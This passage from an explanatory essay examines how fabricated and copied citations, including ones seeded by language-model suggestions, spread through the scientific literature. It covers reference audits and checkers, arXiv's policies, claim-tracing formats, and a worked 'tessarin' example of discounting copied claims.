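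False alarms are a problem because fabricated references are still rare. If a program caught every fabricated reference but also flagged 1% of genuine ones, then at İlter's rate of 0.14%, it would give 140 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 references. Real checkers can do much worse. In Badalova and Mayr's test (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026), five checkers each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of 71 genuine references. Xu and colleagues spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references by hand. More than half were valid academic works, a fifth were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid.

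### Copied or invented again

A fabricated reference in one paper starts to resemble circular citation only when other authors cite the same nonexistent work, since each new citation makes the work look more real.

Xu and colleagues describe a reference to "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" that appears in 16 conference papers and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. No paper has that title, but the work is real and was published in 2020 as "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty".

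The researchers found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosts the paper, returns the wrong title. So the 16 teams may all have made the same mistake by clicking that button, without copying from each other or using a language model. In at least one other case, Xu and colleagues traced a wrong reference from a paper at a leading conference to later papers that copied it.

Their list of repeated errors also includes "Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimising the Description Length of the Weights", which appears in three papers. This is a real 1993 paper by Hinton and van Camp, with one letter of the title changed. The three papers may have got other details wrong, but the list clearly doesn't consist only of imaginary works.

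If an identical reference to a nonexistent work appears in many papers, it is more likely that the reference was copied than that it was invented each time, since different models seldom seem to invent the same paper. But a chatbot can also do the copying, if its model searches the web, finds an existing fabrication and repeats it.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay, a librarian, looks into a nonexistent education paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a human may well have made the original mistake. However, Tay warns that those papers come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

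Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It said the paper existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had cited it. The model treated a copy of the reference as independent support, which is the last step of the loop. However, the claim was only that a paper exists, and nobody knows whether that claim came from a model. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social-media post exposing it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

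Google Scholar makes this kind of mistake easier. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry for the cited work, marked "[CITATION]", and count citations to it. This is useful for old books that were never put online, but it also gives a nonexistent paper a record that people can find and cite. Zhao and colleagues report that references with an entry like this and no traceable publication have become much more common since 2024.

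Their audit accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing a work with the same title. The total therefore includes fabricated references that only one author used, but it can miss those that have spread to several papers. The rule keeps real but obscure works from being counted as fabricated, but it makes the 146,932 a poor measure of how far fabricated references spread from paper to paper.

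A reader who checks an invented reference only by searching for its title may even find a matching document. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* describes a reference to a paper that wasn't in the publication cited. The exact title did appear on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures and bulleted lists where paragraphs should be, and somebody had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. The same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

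Nobody seems to have measured what share of fabricated references other authors cite again. These cases show that some are cited again, and that some of the spread comes from faulty records rather than models.

### If invented references disappear

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* predicts that wholly invented references will probably disappear as models improve. It describes trying and failing to get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, although the model's references still had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers.

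Tay describes a technical fix for made-up references. A search tool can give each document it retrieves a code and let the model cite only those codes. Ordinary software then checks that each code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference from a database. The model can't make up an author or title because it never writes one, but it can still cite a paper for a claim the paper doesn't support.

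The audits haven't shown a decline yet. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off by the end of their data, and Topaz and colleagues found their highest rate in early 2026. But papers published then were often written months earlier, sometimes with older or free models, so a recent improvement wouldn't show up yet. The total also depends on how many people use models for references. If a new model fabricates references half as often but twice as many authors rely on it, the total stays the same.

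The real papers that models suggested may matter more than the references they fabricated. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. If authors accepted such lists without checking anything, 146,932 fabrications would have come with between about 14,000 and 590,000 real papers. This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but at the lower fabrication rate, an audit for fabricated references would miss most of the references that models contributed. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted citing papers suggested by a tool without reading them.

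A hypothesis with real references would pass every audit in this section. Suppose the student supports the tessarin hypothesis by citing a real study of the similar protein in the related disease. The reference has the correct title and authors, and its identifier works. When the review cites the student, that reference would also pass.

Zhao and colleagues say that the more common and harder problem is a real reference attached to a claim it doesn't support. Dead-end citations are one form of this. But the tessarin hypothesis could pass even a check of whether each reference supports its claim, because the study does say what the student claims about the other protein, and the student's paper does link tessarin to the disease. To catch the error, a checker would have to notice that the review dropped the "may" and that nobody in the chain had measured tessarin in a patient.

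If models stop inventing references, the counts in these audits will fall. That would be an improvement, but it would also remove one of the few visible signs that an author had trusted a model without checking. A paper could then repeat a model's unsupported hypothesis while citing only real references.

### Results that a model produced

Some model-written work is now openly disclosed as such. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

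When a result has a Lean proof, it hardly matters that a model wrote it, because anyone can rerun the check. Someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. If the manuscript makes a claim about all whole numbers but the Lean version covers only even ones, the computer will accept the proof, but the manuscript's claim may still be false.

The manuscripts without such proofs are closer to the tessarin hypothesis, though mathematicians can examine their arguments. The risk is that later authors will cite both kinds in the same way, as results from the OpenAI collection. Seeming agreement between two unchecked manuscripts is also weak evidence, since the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice. But their origin is public and dated, so researchers could follow these claims through later papers much more easily than a suggestion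 from a private chat.

A dispute from September 2026 shows what happens when the origin is less clear. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported on 23 September. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

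The enzyme system may be real either way, and experiments can test it. The question for circular citation is whether Claude and the Copenhagen group discovered it independently. If Claude used nothing from the group, their agreement is some evidence that both are right. If it drew on what the group had told it, its answer adds little to theirs, much as the Gambian storyteller added nothing to the family history that Alex Haley had brought with him. Proof that the group shared its findings with Claude wouldn't settle this, because someone would still have to show whether those findings reached the version Anthropic used, either in its training data or in the material it read while working.

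## Tracing claims to their origin and discounting copies

The student in the tessarin example could have stopped the loop by adding a sentence that named the chatbot, gave the date and said that nobody had tested the idea. Other remedies are meant to get authors to include this information, or to recover it later if they don't.

### Labels, bans and reference checkers

Rules that require authors to disclose their use of AI have had little effect so far. Fewer than one in a hundred astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI use. Samsonau (2026) reports in *sciwrite-lint* that all four supercomputing conferences in an earlier audit required disclosure and that no author complied. A general disclosure wouldn't help much with tessarin either. If a model helped with most biomedical papers, readers can't tell from a note that the authors "used AI tools" which hypothesis came from a model.

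According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, the website Hexagon collects AI-generated papers and labels them "pre-preprints", which researchers still have to verify and understand. Readers who find a paper there see that label, but an author who cites the paper elsewhere can leave out the warning, just as they can leave out a hedge such as "may".

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace a table's made-up data with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept these authors' papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. According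 to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

The high threshold protects innocent authors, but it also limits the ban mostly to people who leave obvious traces. The student wouldn't be banned, because the tessarin sentence reads normally and every reference in the paper exists.

Research-integrity specialists warned in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that even the obvious traces may be too numerous to police. A rough calculation supports them. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv submissions were fabricated in August 2025. If the same rate applied and each submission had 45 references, the average for research papers in 2019, volunteers would have about 7,000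 fabricated references to find that month.

arXiv has since tried to reduce their workload. Gault (2026) reports that each researcher may now submit only two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month can't show how many there would have been without the cap. An earlier rule may do more against circular citation, though arXiv introduced it to keep out low-effort machine-written papers. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles in computer science, and reviews are where many hypotheses lose their hedges.

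Authors can also check their own papers before submitting them. Samsonau's sciwrite-lint flags likely citation errors, much as a programmer's linter flags likely mistakes in code. It looks up each reference, checks for retractions, and downloads the cited papers it can find. A small language model is then used to check whether the relevant passages support the author's claim. For a paper with 50 references, the first run takes up to half an hour on the author's own computer.

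Samsonau planted 68 errors in a set of 30 papers, and the program found 67. The errors were citation commands with no matching entry in the reference list and broken cross-references within a paper, both of which software can find without knowing anything about the cited works. The test didn't include an invented reference with a plausible title, or a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain.

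The program did much worse on the errors it reported in unaltered papers. Claude Sonnet judged 14% of 379 warnings correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Many of the false warnings came from searching for references by title alone. Samsonau has since written a better matching system but doesn't give a new figure for the same test.

CiteAudit, a checker that uses several AI agents, is harder to assess. Samsonau found that its developers had announced a benchmark and software but hadn't released either, and the paper was withdrawn from arXiv on 27 April 2026.

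Sciwrite-lint follows citations one level down, which isn't far enough to reach the origin of the tessarin claim. Suppose someone runs it on one of the three papers that cite the review. The program downloads the review and confirms that the review links tessarin to the disease. It also checks that the works in the review's reference list exist, including the student's paper, but it doesn't download them. It would have to open the student's paper to detect that the paper says "may" and that the measurement is missing.

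Samsonau expects deeper searches to become practical as computers improve. If each paper has 45 references, following all of them would mean checking about 2,000 works two levels down and 91,000 three levels down. Following only the citations attached to one claim takes much less work, because authors usually give just a few.

### Claims that carry their evidence

Tracing would be easier if papers recorded which evidence supports which claim in a form software can read. The simplest format is the nanopublication, which states one claim in formal language and records where it came from. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, argue that the format suits settled facts but not open questions. Their example is "mosquitos transmit malaria". In the late nineteenth century this was still in doubt, and a scientist would have wanted to see the evidence. A nanopublication can have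 a part called "Support", but it contains details that help with searching, such as the species and cell type.

A micropublication keeps a claim in the author's own words, including any hedge, and can link it to data, to the methods that produced the data, and to statements in other papers. The smallest micropublication is only a statement and the name of whoever made it. The student's would contain the sentence with "may", the student's name and no data. It could also name the chatbot, since Clark and colleagues' definition of an agent includes anything that makes a document. A program that followed the links back from the review would reach the student's micropublication and find no measurement.

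But the program would have to follow the links to their end. Clark and colleagues use the relation "supports" both for data and for cited statements that back a claim, and they let support carry through a chain of claims. So the student's hypothesis supports the review, and the review supports the papers that cite it. Software that only counted supporting statements would make the same mistake about tessarin as a trusting reader.

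Anyone using the format also has to decide when two sentences make the same claim. Clark and colleagues group sentences that are close enough in meaning and choose one to represent the group, without dropping necessary hedges. An annotator who grouped "may contribute to" with "causes" would lose the distinction between a hypothesis and a firm claim, which matters most here.

*CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) lists 23 relationships between a citing work and a cited one, such as "uses data from", "obtains support from" and "refutes". Shotton says that recording these relationships would make it easier to build citation networks like Greenberg's for β amyloid. A researcher could use these records to separate papers that reuse data from papers that only cite an authority. One relationship is that the two papers share an author, which would help to identify results from the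 same laboratory.

None of the 23 relations specifically means "repeats this claim without adding evidence". An author who cited the student could honestly choose "obtains support from". The ontology also links whole works, so a reader still has to find the relevant sentence in the cited paper.

Neither paper measures whether its format reduces citation errors, and both formats need people to fill them in. Clark and colleagues concede that authors have little incentive to do this, and that an earlier experiment with machine-readable abstracts faltered. They suggest that researchers record claims while taking notes on what they read. A language model could now do much of that work cheaply. But models often make tentative findings sound more certain when they rewrite them, so the record should keep the original sentence next to the model's version.

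Such records would be useful after a retraction. If a journal withdrew the student's paper, a retraction check would flag the review and the one later paper that cites the student directly, but it would miss the three papers that cite only the review. With a record of the whole chain, software could warn readers of all five.

### What to keep out of the corpus

Developers could try to break the last link by removing machine-written text from their models' input, but they would first have to identify it. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that recognised 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it about six months later. That year, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Both detectors and language models have had three years to improve since then.

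Even a perfect detector of model-written text would remove the wrong papers. Language models apparently helped write 77% of biomedical papers from 2025, so a developer who deleted them all would lose most of that year's biomedical experiments. The developer would also keep the student's sentence in the corpus if the student had typed it without help.

Marking model-written text is better than deleting it. A mark could show a later model that another model wrote the passage, while keeping any measurement or proof in it available. For example, deleting OpenAI's computer-checked proofs because a model wrote them would discard true results.

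Chauhan proposes that developers of AI scientist systems publish a "corpus card" describing what their system reads. The card for an imaginary chemistry system lists its sources, the share of negative results among them (8%), how it filters out retracted papers, and the cutoff date of its literature. It also states that the system's own reports stay out of retrieval until a person has audited them.

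That entry would break the shortest version of the loop, in which a system writes a report and finds it again a week later. It wouldn't have prevented the tessarin case, because the student took the idea from a chat and published it in an ordinary paper. The card also doesn't define an audit, and an auditor who checked only that the references existed would let a report about tessarin back in. It would be safer to readmit the report as a record that the system once proposed the idea, and to count it as evidence only if it contained data.

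Chauhan also proposes a score that penalises systems for citing retracted work without a warning. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that do this, so one such citation in 500 gives 0.998. A system that cited only the tessarin papers would get a perfect score, since no journal has retracted any of them. The score does address a real weakness, though. In a study Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small older model, wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned these problems.

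Samsonau suggests using the scores from sciwrite-lint to decide which papers AI systems should read. The part of the score that measures whether references hold up could help a little. The experimental part that rates a paper's scientific contribution isn't ready for this. In a trial on 20 well-known papers, it gave 0.278 to a paper from RECOVERY, a large clinical trial of COVID-19 treatments, and 0.281 to the 2023 paper on LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, so a filter with a cutoff between those scores would have wrongly kept the LK-99 paper and dropped the RECOVERY one.

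### Working out who copied whom

When nobody has recorded where a claim came from, shared mistakes can reveal copying. If several papers give the same wrong page number for an article, for example, their authors probably copied the reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury used such misprints to estimate that authors copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. But an author may read an article carefully and then paste in somebody else's reference to save time, so shared misprints can't show that scientists read only 10–20% of the papers they cite, as Clark and colleagues conclude.

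Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava turned the idea into a general method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). The method estimates the probability that one website copied from another when both list the same kind of facts, such as who wrote a book. As with the wrong Casio date, shared mistakes are the best clue that copying took place.

Suppose that each site gets 20% of its facts wrong when it works alone, that each fact has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other site. For any one fact, the probabilities are:

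| What the two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.2² / 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.071 |

If one site copies another, the two are 1.2 times as likely to share a correct answer as they would be if they worked independently, and 40 times as likely to share a wrong one. One shared mistake is therefore as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared correct answers. A disagreement is evidence against copying, because it is five times as likely if the sites work independently.

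The method then gives each site a vote on every fact and reduces the votes of probable copiers. If a site has a 95% chance of being a copier, and copiers copy 80% of their facts, its vote for an answer that matches the original counts as 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.24 of a full vote. The program uses wrong answers to find the copiers, but it has to discount the copiers' votes to identify those wrong answers. It therefore starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps until the results settle.

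In a companion paper from 2009, the same researchers used the history of each site's updates to help work out which sites copied from which. Later work also tried to separate direct copying from cases where two sites copy a third. The second case matters more for tessarin, since two students who use the same chatbot never see each other's papers.

These methods work best on sources that state hundreds of facts. A paper states the tessarin link only once, and nobody knows whether it is wrong, but an investigator could compare the rest of the paper with another. If two reviews share three misprinted page numbers and one dead-end citation, the second probably took the tessarin claim from the first as well. Those shared errors might survive even if a language model rewrote every sentence, as long as it left the references unchanged.

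### Eight papers about tessarin

A person can trace a single claim by following its citations. Suppose that a few years later a reader finds eight papers that cite earlier work for the link between tessarin and Holm's neuropathy. The reader opens the sources each paper cites for the link, then the sources those cite, and continues until a document gives no further source.

| Paper | What it cites for the link | What is at the end |
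|---|---|---|
| A | The review | The first student's untested hypothesis |
| B | The review | The same hypothesis |
| C | The review and the student's paper | The same hypothesis |
| D | A second student's paper | Another untested hypothesis |
| E | A study of the similar protein | Nothing about tessarin |
| F | A study of 20 patients | Raised tessarin |
| G | A conference abstract | Raised tessarin in the same 20 patients |
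| H | A study of 30 other patients | Normal tessarin |

The reader sorts these end points by what they contain. Papers A to D lead to conjectures, and E leads to a dead end. F, G and H lead to data, but H misrepresents its source, which found nothing unusual.

Next, the reader merges end points with the same origin. The abstract in G and the study in F describe the same patients, so they count once. Papers often describe the same group of patients in slightly different ways, so the reader may have to compare the hospital, dates and ages, or write to the researchers. This leaves two experiments from the eight papers, one for the link and one against it.

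Finally, the reader recomputes the probability that the link is real, starting from 0.10. As before, suppose an experiment finds raised tessarin 60% of the time if the link is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The positive study then has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, and the negative one a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5. Together they give 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.14. If the reader had counted F and G as separate studies, the probability would have been 0.33. If the reader had treated each paper as a separate experiment with a ratio of 3, it would have been 0.999.

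A reader can't find a study by following citations if nobody cites it, and authors in the β amyloid network neglected most of the critical studies. So the reader should also search directly for measurements of tessarin in patients. One more negative study of the same quality would lower the probability to 0.08, which is below the reader's starting probability.

The tessarin measurement counts in full in this calculation even if the patients' doctors got the idea for it from a chatbot, because the result could have come out either way. The chatbot's role would matter if it had suggested 50 proteins and the doctors had tested them all but published only the positive results. With a false-positive rate of 20%, they could expect ten positive results even if none of the proteins was connected to the disease.

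The reader also doesn't need to know whether the two students thought of tessarin themselves. Nobody can recover the chats, but untested guesses add no support whether or not they share an origin. The missing history matters more when the guess itself carries information. If both students were experts with good judgement, their independent agreement would be worth something, and the reader would want to know whether they had asked the same chatbot.

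A document that appears to contain data needs more care because it may be fake, like the Tin Man case report. For an important claim, the reader should ask for the records behind the measurement. The whole procedure takes too long to use on every sentence in a paper, so it makes most sense for claims that would change a treatment or justify an expensive experiment.

### A text as the fact that somebody wrote it

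A world-modelling system would have to trace millions of claims to their origins and discount the copies. In the Scientist AI design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out in 2025, a system that reads "tessarin causes Holm's neuropathy" takes as true only that somebody wrote the sentence. It treats the cause of the disease as a separate, unobserved fact. One part of the system produces theories that could explain its observations, and another estimates how probable statements are under those theories.

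The author might have written the sentence after measuring tessarin, after reading about it in a review, or after making it up to get a grant. The sentence's value as evidence depends on which explanation is true. By considering these explanations, the system could read the flood of flat-Earth pages that Fornasiere and colleagues imagine and conclude that many people write such things, without concluding that the Earth is flat.

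But the right explanation has to be among those the system considers, so it has to allow for the possibility that an author was repeating one of the system's own answers. If the first student took the idea from the system, it will go wrong by assuming that authors learn about tessarin only from patients or each other.

Suppose the system finds six texts that name tessarin and considers two explanations equally likely at the start. In one, six authors did separate experiments with the reliability used above. In the other, the first author took the idea from the system and would have published it half the time, true or not, and the other five copied it. If the link is real, the probability of finding all six texts is

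0.5 × 0.6⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.273

and if it isn't,

0.5 × 0.2⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.250

The ratio is only 1.09, so the probability of the link rises from 0.10 to 0.11. A system that used only the first explanation would raise it to 0.99.

The system has to account for the possibility that one of its answers could be the source of all six texts, so discounting each text separately isn't enough. If it assumed that each author, independently of the others, had an even chance of having done an experiment or of having taken the idea from the system, each text would have a ratio of 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6. Six of them would still raise the probability to 0.63.

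The system would do even better with a dated log of its own answers. If the log showed that the system had suggested tessarin a year before the student's paper, the second explanation would become more likely. If the log showed no mention of tessarin before the paper, the system could rule itself out as the source. The log could record claims and dates without users' names. It would be useless for common claims, because a system that often tells people that smoking causes cancer can't learn anything from finding that they write it too.

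Even a complete log wouldn't cover other companies' chatbots. If they were trained on much the same corpus, they may make the same guesses, and the system would treat their users as independent sources. Companies could let each other search their logs for a specific claim, but they would have to agree on how to do this without exposing private conversations.

In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' 2026 version of the design, a system's answers can affect the data for a later training run, so the later system would need the earlier system's log as well as its own. Developers have to start keeping the earlier log before that system answers any questions, because a later search of the literature would find the student's paper but not the chat that led to it.
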